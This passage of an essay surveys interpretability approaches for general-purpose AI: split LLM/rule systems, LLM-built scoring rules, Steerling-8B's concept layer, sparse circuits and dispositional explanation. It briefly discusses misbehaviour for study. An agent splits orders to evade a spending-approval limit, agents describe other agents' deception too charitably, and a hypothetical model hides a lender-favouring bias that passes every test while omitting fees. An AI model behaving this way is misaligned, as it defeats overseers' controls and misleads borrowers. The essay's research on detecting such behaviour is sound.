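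People also have to be willing to overrule the model. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites a randomised study by Anthropic of expert data analysts working with AI agents. The researchers randomly assigned each agent a preference about matters such as which outcome to measure and which groups to compare. The analysts followed the agent in 86% of these choices, and in 92% of the choices of outcome measure. Because the preferences were random, the merits of the options cannot explain such a high rate of agreement. Following the agent was not always a mistake, though, since some of the options may have been equally good.

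Human checking can therefore replace transparency only where the evidence is available and the checker looks at it. Such evidence is rarely available for predictions about a person's future, but it is available for a fact that a model has copied from a document. This difference is the basis for splitting the work between a general-purpose model and a transparent one.

### Letting the language model read and a transparent model decide

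Suppose a lender receives loan applications as letters instead of forms. A language model reads each letter and answers three questions: whether the applicant has a regular income, whether she has paid every bill on time this year, and whether she has no other loans. Under a published rule, the lender then approves anyone with at least two favourable answers.

If the model gets each answer right 97% of the time, and errors are independent, all three answers are right in 0.97³ = 91.3% of loan files, and about 9% of files contain an error. Both the clerk and the applicant can compare each answer with the sentence it came from. If the clerk catches four errors in five, the share of files with an error falls to 1.8%.

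Most of the remaining risk is in files that the lender can identify from the rule. An applicant with three favourable answers is wrongly refused only if the model gets at least two of them wrong, which happens 0.3% of the time. An applicant with two favourable answers and one unfavourable one is wrongly refused 5.7% of the time, because a mistake about either favourable answer is usually enough. The lender can tell the clerk to spend her time on files with one or two favourable answers. If a language model had made the whole decision, the lender would have no published threshold for identifying the close files.

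*Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) tested this division of labour on six medical risk scores. A language model read a patient's note and marked each input as present, absent or unknown, with a supporting quotation. Ordinary code discarded any answer whose quotation did not appear word for word in the note, then calculated every total that was still possible. For example, the HEART score for chest pain counts 0 to 3 points as low risk and 4 to 6 as moderate. If a note documents two points and omits only a blood test worth up to two more, the total could be from 2 to 4, so the system asks the clinician for the test. If the note documents no points and omits the same test, the total cannot exceed 2, so the system does not ask.

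On 1,200 synthetic emergency cases, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the reader, this method put 99.4% of patients in the right category. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model that handled the whole task as an agent, got 99.6% right. When the simulated clinician sometimes gave wrong answers or none, the split system was right in 87.0% of cases and the agent in 83.5%. In 2.7% of those cases, the agent also gave an answer before the facts had settled the category, which the code never did. When the notes were untidy, the agent was slightly more accurate, with 99.8% right compared with 98.6% for the split system.

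The largest error in the experiment came from the code treating anything the note left out as normal, which put 8.5% of patients in too low a risk category. The loan example has the same weakness, since a letter that does not mention other loans does not prove there are none. A clerk who checks only the quotations would miss this, so the rule needs a third answer, "unknown".

These accuracy figures measure agreement with the score's formula, not whether the patients became ill. The notes were also cleaner than real ones. Of 584 real case reports, only 52% contained enough information to determine the category.

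Turning text into fields can lose information as well. *ClinStructor* (2025) converted admission notes into answers to 50 standard questions and predicted deaths in intensive care from the answers. The AUC was 2–3% lower than when using the notes directly. A hospital might accept this in return for control over which facts the model uses, but a strict reading of Rudin's rule would permit the black box because the two models are not "equally accurate".

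The split gives transparency only if the part that decides is transparent. In *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026), a language model extracts the facts about a child with suspected appendicitis, but boosted trees calculate the risk, so a doctor can check the inputs but cannot follow the calculation. The fields that the language model fills in also need to be facts. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) studies whether a language model's scores of messages by residents of correctional facilities predict reoffending. Researchers can compare such scores with human ratings, but a resident who disputes his score cannot point to a line in his messages that proves it wrong. If a points table used that score, most of the judgement would move into a field that nobody can check.

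### Letting the language model write the rule

A language model can also help to build the transparent model and then take no part in its use. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, had one write rules for tasks that included predicting rearrest from the COMPAS records and default from FICO's data. The model sees up to 100 past cases and proposes one rule as a short piece of code. Each case carries a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the rule picks out positive cases with total weight *p* and negative cases with total weight *q*, it receives a score of

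α = ½ ln(*p*/*q*),

apart from a small correction that avoids division by zero. With *p* at 0.3 and *q* at 0.1, α is 0.55. The procedure then multiplies the weights of the positive cases the rule picked out by e^(−α) and those of the negative ones by e^α, which brings both totals to 0.17 before it rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The old rule is now no better than a coin toss on the cases it picks out, so the language model has to find something new. To classify a person, a computer adds up the scores of the rules that apply, plus a fixed starting value, and looks at the sign of the total.

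Kumar and colleagues compared these rules with those from a conventional search given samples of the same size. On average, over seven datasets with 1,200 training cases each, the language model's rules were wrong 22.5% of the time and the conventional ones 23.4%. When the researchers added summary statistics to the prompt, the language model's rules also outperformed those from CORELS, the algorithm that produced the three-rule list for rearrest, at every training size they compared. The median rule set had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, depending on the setting. The gains are small, but they mean that a deployer can use a language model's background knowledge without relying on the model for each decision.

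In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) made checklists for doctors in a similar way. A language model proposed rules without seeing individual records, code tested each rule against patient data, and a further check removed rules that made no medical sense. One checklist, for the risk of death from cystic fibrosis, gives a point each for long courses of intravenous antibiotics, a fall in lung function of at least 15% from the best in five years, lung function at or below 50% of the expected level, and lung function at or below 30%. Two points mean high risk, so a patient at 30% qualifies on that measurement alone because it scores both of the last two points.

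Across eight hospital tasks, the checklists had an average AUC of 0.71, close to the 0.72 of logistic regression. A single language model working without the tests and feedback averaged 0.59, so these data checks accounted for much of the performance. Eighteen clinicians compared the checklists with scores from another method. They were told to assume equal accuracy, and they preferred to use the checklists in 81% of judgements.

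A readable rule can still predict the wrong thing. Zhang and Coston studied one cause, which they call decision dependency, where past decisions changed the outcomes in the data. For example, 400 families with identical records might be reported to a child-welfare agency. The agency investigates 300 and gives them help, and 30 of those are reported again. It leaves the other 100 alone, and 40 are reported again. A model fitted to all 400 gives a risk of 70/400, or 17.5%. But the screener needs to know the risk if the agency does nothing, which is 40%, provided that the two groups are otherwise alike. If she followed a points table built on the 17.5%, she would ignore the kind of families that the help had protected.

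In this case the remedy is to train only on families the agency left alone. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predicting risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment. Without a hint, none of the six older models handled the problem correctly in child welfare or healthcare. The five newer ones did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of healthcare responses. In another 57% of the child-welfare responses, the newer models mentioned the problem in their explanations, but their code didn't fix it. When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, 99–100% of the code was correct. So a language model can write a sound rule for a fixed decision, but someone has to specify the decision properly first.

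### Advice that nobody records as a decision

People often use general-purpose models very differently from the way a lender uses a scoring system. A loan officer asks for a summary of a file, or a manager asks for a draft refusal letter, and neither thinks the model has decided anything. A natural reply is that the loan itself is still a decision, and the lender can require every refusal to come from the points table. A slanted summary then matters only if it changes one of the fields.

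The more people follow a model's advice, the stronger the case for giving that use its own transparent model. The analysts in Anthropic's study mostly followed the advice they got. Judges seem less influenced by risk scores. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on these scores in criminal justice, concludes that introducing them has so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This is also a reason not to expect too much of transparent models, since a judge can understand a score and still ignore it.

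This view fails where no institution makes the decision. Someone with chest pain at night may ask a chatbot whether to call an ambulance. A hospital could use the HEART score, but the person at home has no blood test and no doctor to complete the score. The stakes are as high as in the emergency department, but no deployer has adopted triage as a use and so could build a transparent model for it.

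### Repurposing without telling anyone

If a bank buys a general-purpose assistant for drafting emails, an employee may start pasting loan applications into it. Nobody has declared a new use, so nobody compares the assistant with a points table. This is Rudin's problem of recycled models, but harder to notice. Someone who recycles the three-rule list for rearrest as a test for housing benefit can at least see that it uses prior offences to predict arrest. A general-purpose assistant shows no such mismatch, because it gives a fluent answer to almost any question.

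Defenders of the view can propose inspecting decisions instead of software. If a bank must keep the points behind every refusal, a refusal without points is evidence that someone has bypassed the table, even if the bank never learns which tool the employee used. This check would work well in lending, where the records already exist. It would not catch an employee who asks the assistant for a verdict and then fills in the fields to match, although an auditor might by comparing a sample of fields with the original letters. Where an organisation keeps no record of its decisions, as when a manager chooses whom to invite for an informal chat about a job, there is nothing to inspect.

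### Long agent runs

An agent that works for hours makes thousands of choices about what to read, what to try and when to stop. Nobody could build a transparent model for each choice, and even rare errors add up. If an agent makes 2,000 choices, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a serious mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

Most of these choices have no effect on anyone until the agent acts, so a deployer could put transparent rules only where the agent spends money, sends a message or deletes a record. Rules can also help people review a run. Kumar and colleagues describe how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. Its researchers worked with AI agents to write simple text patterns that sorted messages. They did this instead of having agents classify the messages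 directly because METR had found that agents tended to describe other agents' reasoning and deception too charitably.

Such rules can fail when their writers don't foresee a harm. Suppose a clinic lets an agent order supplies and requires a manager's approval above £500. The agent can spend £5,400 without approval by placing twelve orders of £450. The clinic can add a limit on monthly spending, but it will think to do so only if it foresees this pattern or has already seen it happen. People have had decades to learn which outcomes matter and which inputs to record for lending, bail and triage. But with an agent that can do almost any office task, the deployer has to write the rules before knowing which of the agent's actions will be high-stakes.

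## The view that general-purpose models can be built to be transparent

Developers can choose how a model computes even if they can't foresee what people will use it for. On this view, they should stop looking for constraints specific to one domain, such as requiring missed payments to always push the output in the same direction, and impose constraints that hold in every use. The lender and the debt charity would then get the same kind of explanation of an output, even though the developer knew of neither when training began.

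Two groups have built such models. Guide Labs, an AI company, adds a layer to its model that computes each output score as a sum of contributions from concepts, many of them named. Researchers at OpenAI set almost all of a model's connections to zero so that people can trace the rest.

### A layer of concepts before the output

Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from June 2026, describes Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. The company sells this technology, and its *Introducing Clarity* presents a platform that runs on Steerling-8B and invites partners to get in touch.

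An ordinary language model turns its input text into a hidden state *h*, a list of numbers for each position in the text. Its output layer holds another list, *w*, for each token (a word or piece of a word). The model computes a token's score, *h*·*w*, by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to appear in the output. This procedure does not assign a meaning to the numbers in *h*.

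Steerling-8B takes the hidden state apart before scoring anything:

1. A small network gives each of 33,732 labelled concepts an activation between 0 and 1. Every concept also has an embedding, its own list of 4,096 numbers. The model multiplies the embeddings by the activations and adds them up to get *k*, the labelled part of the hidden state.
2. Another small network does the same for 101,196 "discovered" concepts, which the model forms during training and which have no labels. Their sum is *u*.
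3. The model subtracts both sums from the hidden state, which leaves the residual, *r* = *h* − *k* − *u*.
4. The output layer computes each token's score as *k*·*w* + *u*·*w* + *r*·*w*.

The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score is a sum of separate contributions. A concept's contribution is its activation times the product of its embedding with *w*. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 discovered concepts contribute at any position.

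Suppose an employee pastes in a loan application and asks for a decision, and the model is about to write either "refuse" or "approve". The score for "refuse" might break down as follows, using invented numbers.

| Source | Activation | Effect per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled: loan default | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Labelled: consumer credit | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Labelled: polite tone | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
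| Discovered concept 512 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Residual | | | 0.8 |
| **Score for "refuse"** | | | **6.4** |

Suppose "approve" scores 5.4, including −0.9 from the loan-default activation. "Refuse" scores 6.4, which is 1.0 higher, so it is e^1.0, or 2.7, times as likely as "approve". Setting the loan-default activation to zero and changing nothing else lowers "refuse" to 2.8 and raises "approve" to 6.3, so "approve" becomes 33 times as likely as "refuse". Anyone with the two breakdowns can calculate this without running the model again.

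The three parts always add up to *h* because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave over. Replacing every embedding with random numbers would give an equally exact sum, with a larger residual. Guide Labs warns that a decomposition can be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous" when most of the score comes from the residual. The value of the layer therefore depends on how much the concepts contribute to the score and whether their labels are right.

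### How the concepts get their labels

To build the list of labels, Guide Labs split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages and had a language model describe each passage with free-form tags. Software grouped the 14 million distinct tags into clusters, discarded incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates. Nearly all the resulting labels describe content. About 80 describe tone, 38 mark references to demographic groups, and eight relate to alignment. A smaller model then labelled the 11 billion passages of the training text.

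A label records that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, without saying where. Training therefore combines the activations *a* at the passage's tokens into one probability that the concept appears at least once:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…(1 − *a*ₙ).

With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 at three tokens, *P* is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. Training pushes *P* towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't. A second penalty pushes the discovered concepts to reproduce the part of the hidden state that the labelled concepts miss, and a third discourages the two groups from carrying the same information.

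### Five conditions and three kinds of attribution

Where Rudin defines interpretability by the domain, Guide Labs defines it by a type of question about an output. A model is inherently interpretable for that type of question if its training secures five conditions:

1. *Nativeness*: the concepts or inputs that the answer cites take part in computing the output.
2. *Agreement*: the answer predicts, within a stated tolerance, how the score would change if someone altered one of them.
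3. *Validity*: training has prepared the model for the altered states that such a test creates.
4. *Interpretation*: each description is accurate about what its variable encodes.
5. *Coverage*: the cited variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the model reports the rest as a residual.

Concept attribution, the breakdown in the table, meets nativeness and agreement through its arithmetic. Interpretation and coverage are matters for measurement.

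Input attribution identifies which parts of the prompt mattered by comparing each token with its absence. Validity matters most here because an ordinary language model is not trained on missing words, so its response to one may be erratic. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which is trained to fill in masked tokens, so it has learned to treat a mask as a position that holds no information. The method moves from the mask to the real token in small steps and adds up the changes in the score.

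Training-data attribution retrieves passages from the training text that resemble the output. Guide Labs does not claim that these passages caused the output. Attribution is defined as comparing texts in the model's own representation, but the working system stores representations from a second model and uses a trained converter to translate between the two. A retrieved passage may help someone check a fact, but it is weak evidence of where the model learned it.

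### What the layer costs

Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on 150 billion more in a "mid-training" stage that targeted its weaknesses. The concept layer makes up about 4% of the parameters. On seven benchmarks, the model averages 51.6%, about a tenth below the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. It scores higher than Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and lower than OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The other models also differ from it in data and design, so these scores can't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance.

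The scaling experiments come closer to doing so. Guide Labs trained many small models with and without the layer, using both the diffusion design and the usual left-to-right one, and fitted curves relating compute to prediction error (loss). The company describes the layer as shifting the curves by a small, fixed offset, so the layer did not appear to hurt performance more at larger scales. The largest of these runs used 3 × 10²⁰ operations with the layer and 10²⁰ without it, whereas Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²². The curves forecast a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72 (lower is better). That is a good forecast across a 250-fold increase in compute. But it concerns only models with the layer, and estimating how much the layer hurts performance at eight billion parameters still requires extrapolating from much smaller pairs of models.

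The Guide Labs paper *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design in which the model had no residual and computed every score from concepts alone. Guide Labs later compared versions with and without the residual at small scale. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, accuracy levelled off at about 31% without the residual and 36% with it. Guessing gives 25%. The company kept the residual. Rudin's claim that transparency need not reduce accuracy did not hold for the stricter version, at least with these concepts.

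### How much of a prediction has a label

Guide Labs measures coverage by comparing the sizes of the three terms in the score, ignoring their signs. The measure is

(|*k*·*w*| + |*u*·*w*|) / (|*k*·*w*| + |*u*·*w*| + |*r*·*w*|).

Coverage averages 87.6% for Steerling-8B, which leaves 12.4% for the residual. The 87.6% combines labelled and discovered concepts, so it does not measure the share from labelled concepts alone. In the loan example, the labelled concepts contribute 3.8, the discovered one 1.8 and the residual 0.8. Coverage is therefore 87.5%, but the labelled share is only 59%. If the labelled concepts had contributed 0.6 and the discovered one 5.0, coverage would still be 87.5%, but a refused applicant would learn only that "discovered concept 512" had determined the outcome.

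People can try to name a discovered concept afterwards by looking at the tokens it makes more likely. The name would be a post-hoc explanation, but the quantity it described would be a real part of the computation. For now, deployers most need to know the labelled share, which the published measure does not provide.

### Whether a label matches its concept

Even a labelled concept may do something other than its label suggests. A forum post about *Steerling-8B* objected that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable "without the attributed concepts actually having causal effect" on its decisions. The concepts do affect the score, because the score is the sum of their contributions, and a concept that contributes 3.6 raises it by 3.6. But this does not establish that the concept represents what its label says.

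Guide Labs calls this problem concept leakage and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. In the loan case, the loan-default activation might rise for applicants from certain postcodes. The breakdown would then attribute the refusal to loan default, which would be misleading even though the arithmetic was correct.

The company's study with human raters is better evidence about the concept labels than about the model. Nine people looked at the words most characteristic of 100 concepts in the training text. In 55% of their responses they judged the words to form a recognisable concept, and in 17% they judged them incoherent or noisy. For 34 of the concepts, raters then scored possible labels from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The official labels averaged 3.98, labels written by people 3.50, and labels of similar concepts 2.72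 or less. So the labels are good summaries of passages, but the raters did not see what the concepts do inside Steerling-8B.

To check the model itself, Guide Labs takes the tokens whose scores each concept raises most and has another language model rate how well they fit the concept's label. The average rating is 3.77 out of 5. One small-scale experiment suggests that training only for good predictions pulls concepts away from their labels. Early in training, the model uses the correct labels in place of its own activations, and the share of these substitutions then falls. When Guide Labs let the share fall to zero, the rating stalled near 2.6, compared with 3.7 when half the substitutions continued. But when the company phased out the substitutions during mid-training, the rating held steady, so meanings that a model learns early can last through at least 150 billion tokens of further training.

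Experiments that intervene on the concepts give mixed evidence. Guide Labs added the embeddings of 72 concepts to the hidden states of a late pretraining checkpoint and had a language model judge whether the resulting text expressed each concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score was 1.07, compared with 0.03 without intervention. But about a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the intervention was. Guide Labs attributes this to the lack of such interventions in the model's training. After mid-training that included exercises in responding to them, the average rose to 1.25. This training makes the model easier to control, but a model that has learned to respond when a concept is added may still use that concept for something else when no one intervenes.

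Tests on people would be better evidence than ratings by a language model, because an account can seem clear to readers and still mislead them. *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, which compared vision models and found general ones harder to understand, measured both understanding and confidence, using responses from 377 participants. In the pointing test, participants saw nine images that strongly activated a feature, with heat maps of where it responded, and then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new image. A score of 50 is chance level and 100 is perfect.

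| Model | Training | Pointing score |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | labelled images | 80.3 |
| CLIP | general | 79.7 |
| DINOv3 | general | 79.6 |
| SigLIP | general | 71.4 |
| DINOv2 | general | 71.0 |

All four general models are the same size as ViT-B but score well below it, though two nearly match ViT-S. In the written test, participants also rated their own confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, although other participants' descriptions of its features agreed least. A concept label could produce the same false confidence.

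These results seem to conflict with Guide Labs' finding that its measures of interpretability improve as models get more compute. But nobody trained the vision models to be understandable to people, whereas Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B towards its labels. People best understood the features that responded to small, definite regions of an image, and DINOv3's training explicitly encourages such features. The correlation is only suggestive, but it fits the view that a developer can make a general-purpose model easier to understand by training for that.

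### Models with most of their connections removed

The concept layer explains the last step of a computation. In Steerling-8B, the 32 transformer layers before it determine how active each concept is, and they are as hard to follow as those of any other model. Guide Labs says its definition does not amount to "total mechanistic transparency". Researchers who want to read those earlier layers need to constrain the connections themselves.

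In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually raised the share of zeros until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections is much easier to trace than one connected to thousands of others.

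The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which a model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of components that can still do the task when every other component is frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

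The circuit for quotation marks has 12 components and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark. Another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. When the researchers froze the few components of a circuit and left the rest of the model running, performance on that circuit's task collapsed.

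Such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they do not expect the method ever to produce a frontier model. In a later post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao called the need to train a special model "a downside of our approach", but he accepts it because it makes the circuits clean.

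The researchers hope instead to learn from small sparse models what to look for in large ordinary ones. As a first step, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's internal activity into the other's. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model. The ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark where a double one belonged.

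The full model may not use these circuits. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results and presented evidence that the circuits are unfaithful to the model's "true computations". Pruning can find unfaithful circuits because it searches for any small set of components that can do the task, and the full model may do the task another way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing components at their averages is an imperfect test.

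Their method also brings back a fixed task, because somebody has to choose the two continuations before looking for a circuit. It therefore doesn't help with uses that nobody has listed. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed that requirement by studying single weights across all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short program to pick out such places.

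They then tested the program on new text. Suppose removing the weight raises the prediction error by 0.0010. If restoring it only at the places the program picks out leaves the error 0.0002 above its original level, the program accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. If restoring it only at the other places leaves the error 0.0009 above that level, those places account for 10%. A description passes if the program accounts for at least 75% of the effect, the other places account for at most 25%, and the program picks out no more than half of all places.

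About 15% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in a second sparse model had a description that passed reliably, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparsity therefore makes a large difference, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still lack a short description. A passing description also covers only when a weight matters, and finding out what the weight does would take more work.

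### From one output to other uses

Even if every label in the loan example is right, the breakdown explains only why the model wrote "refuse" on this occasion. It does not show how the model will treat the next thousand applicants, which the lender also needs to know, or what the model tends to do with callers in distress, which the charity needs to know.

Defenders of concept layers can partly answer this by pointing out that the embeddings and the output layer are the same in every use. One unit of activation for "loan default" always adds 4.0 to the score for "refuse", whether the model is assessing a borrower or drafting a complaint. Since activations are never negative, the direction of the effect is also fixed. The developer can guarantee this form of monotonicity without knowing how the model will be used, and people can inspect it before the model is deployed.

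The points table in the earlier credit score guarantees more than Steerling-8B does, because it also fixes how an applicant's record turns into points. In Steerling-8B, nothing constrains how the transformer layers turn a third missed payment into an activation. The lender therefore knows how the loan default concept affects the word "refuse", but not whether another missed payment makes that concept more active.

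The labels are also poorly suited to describing how a model behaves, because most of them describe what a passage is about. A "fraud" concept would be active while the model writes a crime novel, but it could stay inactive while the model misleads a customer without mentioning fraud. A tendency to mislead people might instead appear among the discovered concepts, which have no labels, or in the residual.

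The amount of detail is another obstacle. If an agent writes 10,000 tokens and 160 concepts contribute to each, its record contains 1.6 million contributions. Guide Labs shortens the record by adding up the contributions within each passage. For future work, it proposes letting people monitor an agent's concepts during a run and correct the agent before it finishes, and rewarding models for the concepts they use to reach a decision. The second idea would also reward a model whose labelled concepts looked acceptable while other parts of the hidden state determined its decisions.

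Sparse circuits are a better answer where people can read them. In another of OpenAI's tasks, a model has to close a list of numbers with one bracket, or with two if the list sits inside another list. Gao and colleagues found that the circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and writes two brackets when the average is high enough. From this they predicted, before testing it, that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

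Handling brackets is far simpler than the conduct that worries lenders and regulators. Responding to leogao's (2025) forum post announcing the paper, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked how the method could scale to circuits for a model's "high-level goals and principles", which presumably involve far more than a couple of neurons. Gao and colleagues concede that capable models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description. They suggest the narrower project of connecting a sparse model to a frontier model and training it only on cases of deception, refusal or goal-seeking. Someone would still have to choose the target in advance, but it would be a tendency of the model instead of a decision about a borrower.

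## The view that explanation should target dispositions and goals

If nobody can list a general-purpose model's uses, it is most useful to know what stays the same across them. The lender and the debt charity give the model different instructions and different people's letters, but they run the same weights. If those weights make the model favour whoever deploys it, it may do so for the lender, the charity and a business that does not exist yet. An explanation of why it wrote "refuse" about one applicant does not show whether it has this tendency.

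People who take this view want to explain a model's dispositions and latent goals. A *disposition* is what a model tends to do across a range of circumstances, including ones that have not occurred. Regulators call dispositions "propensities", and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes them from capabilities, which are what a system can do. For example, an assistant may be able to write a misleading letter but almost never write one. A *latent goal* is an aim that would explain the model's conduct across many situations, whether or not the model ever states it.

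### One output and a range of contexts

An explanation of an output starts with one input *x* and one output *y*, and identifies what in *x* and in the model's computation produced *y* instead of something else. A dispositional explanation starts with a behaviour *B* and a class of contexts *C*. A context *c* is everything the model receives, including the deployer's instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. The disposition is the function

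*p*(*c*) = the probability that the model shows *B* in context *c*, for every *c* in *C*,

and the explanation has to account for how *p* changes as *c* changes.

Let *B* be leaving out a fee when telling someone about a loan. The probabilities might look like this, using invented numbers.

| | Borrower has the list of fees | Borrower has no list |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's assistant | 1% | 40% |
| Debt charity's assistant | 1% | 2% |

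Suppose the lender's assistant leaves out a £200 fee, and the explanation is that the borrower asked only about monthly payments. That could be accurate, but it would not show that the model leaves out the fee for two in five of the borrowers who cannot look it up, or why it treats the charity's callers differently. An overall failure rate would also hide the pattern, because the rate is only 4.9% if nine in ten of the lender's borrowers have the list.

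Nobody can observe a disposition directly, so *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes inferring it from patterns of behaviour across prompts, contexts and small changes to them, as psychologists do with anxiety or risk tolerance. Some dispositions do harm at both extremes. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of choosing between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option pays most on average, at $15. In the paper's model, a moderately risk-averse system almost always succeeds, while reckless and over-cautious systems do badly. The usual model of capability, in which more ability always means more success, is a special case of this model.

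### Two models that pass the same tests

Individual outputs may not show which disposition a model has. Suppose Model P computes a score *f*(*x*) and mentions the fee whenever the score is above zero. Model Q follows the same rule but uses the score *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*), where *g*(*x*) is a large negative number if the deployer is a lender and the borrower has no list of fees, and zero otherwise. The developer gives the borrower a list of fees in every test, because the graders need one to mark the answers, so both models mention the fee in the same tests.

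P and Q then agree on every test. Breakdowns of their scores like those Steerling-8B produces would also match, since *g* contributes nothing to any tested output. All the explanations would be true, but nobody could tell from them which model they had. To find the difference, the developer has to test a borrower without a list or discover *g* inside the model. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that researchers often look inside models because many algorithms can compute the same function. They add that behaviour should still guide the search, since unexpected failures suggest what mechanism to look for.

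Goals are even harder to identify. Even someone who knew all four probabilities in the table could explain the 40% in several ways. The model might aim to raise the lender's revenue. It might avoid unwelcome topics, although the charity's 2% counts against that, because the fee is just as unwelcome there. Or it might have no aim and just write in the style of sales material, which rarely dwells on fees. To test whether revenue or style explains the behavior, a tester could tell the model that the lender will be fined for hiding any fee, and that the fine will be much larger than the fee. The model should then mention the fee if it aims to raise revenue, but it has no such reason to change if it is only copying sales material.

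### Why active concepts are not enough

The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should explain models in terms of *propositional attitudes*, which are attitudes such as belief, desire or a degree of confidence towards something that can be true or false. A list of active concepts does not identify the proposition, because "kill" and "humans" are both active whether a model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition. In another of his examples, a model represents members of some group being denied loans. The model may be describing discrimination if this is a belief, or about to discriminate if it is a goal. Steerling-8B's labelled concepts could be equally active in both cases.

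Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, in which one system records another's attitudes over time. In his sample log, a system playing chess has the goal of winning, judges with confidence 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, adopts that move as a goal and makes it. A complete log is probably impossible, because a system that believes one thing arguably also believes infinitely many trivial consequences of it. A log could instead cover only the active attitudes, or answer queries about particular ones.

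He distinguishes *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from *dispositional* ones, which a system has even when they are inactive. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France. In a neural network, activations would encode the occurrent attitudes and weights the dispositional ones. Model Q's bias towards lenders is always in its weights but has no effect in any test, so a log of the tested conversations would omit it, however accurately the log recorded the activations.

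Chalmers also distinguishes *explainability*, which is explanation for ordinary people, such as a patient who wants to know why she received a diagnosis, from *interpretability*, which is explanation for theorists and includes thought logging. Rudin was mainly concerned with the prisoner who has to check his own score. Moving from outputs to dispositions therefore changes who the explanation is for as well as what it explains.

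Even if AI systems have no minds, and so no beliefs or desires, Chalmers argues that a looser notion of these states is enough for prediction. We can usefully describe a thermostat as representing the temperature as 60 degrees and aiming for 70 without deciding whether it has a mind. It is harder to work out what an internal state represents. Philosophers mostly appeal to evidence about *information* (what makes the state active) and *use* (what the state causes). AI researchers are better placed than psychologists to collect both kinds of evidence, because they can read and alter nearly everything inside a network.

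### Belief and desire as dispositions

On one popular philosophical account, beliefs and desires are bundles of dispositions. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote Robert Stalnaker's version. Someone desires an outcome if she tends to act in ways that would produce it in a world where her beliefs were true. She believes a claim if she tends to act in ways that would satisfy her desires in a world where that claim and her other beliefs were true.

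Each definition mentions the other, so a single action can't establish either. Suppose an assistant recommends an expensive loan. It may aim to save the borrower money and wrongly represent the loan as cheap, or it may aim to earn the lender money and represent the price correctly. A tester can distinguish these explanations with a *counterfactual experiment*, which changes one part of the input and samples again. If the tester adds a clear statement of the price and the recommendation changes, the first explanation fits better. If the recommendation stays the same even though the model has taken in the correction, the second fits better.

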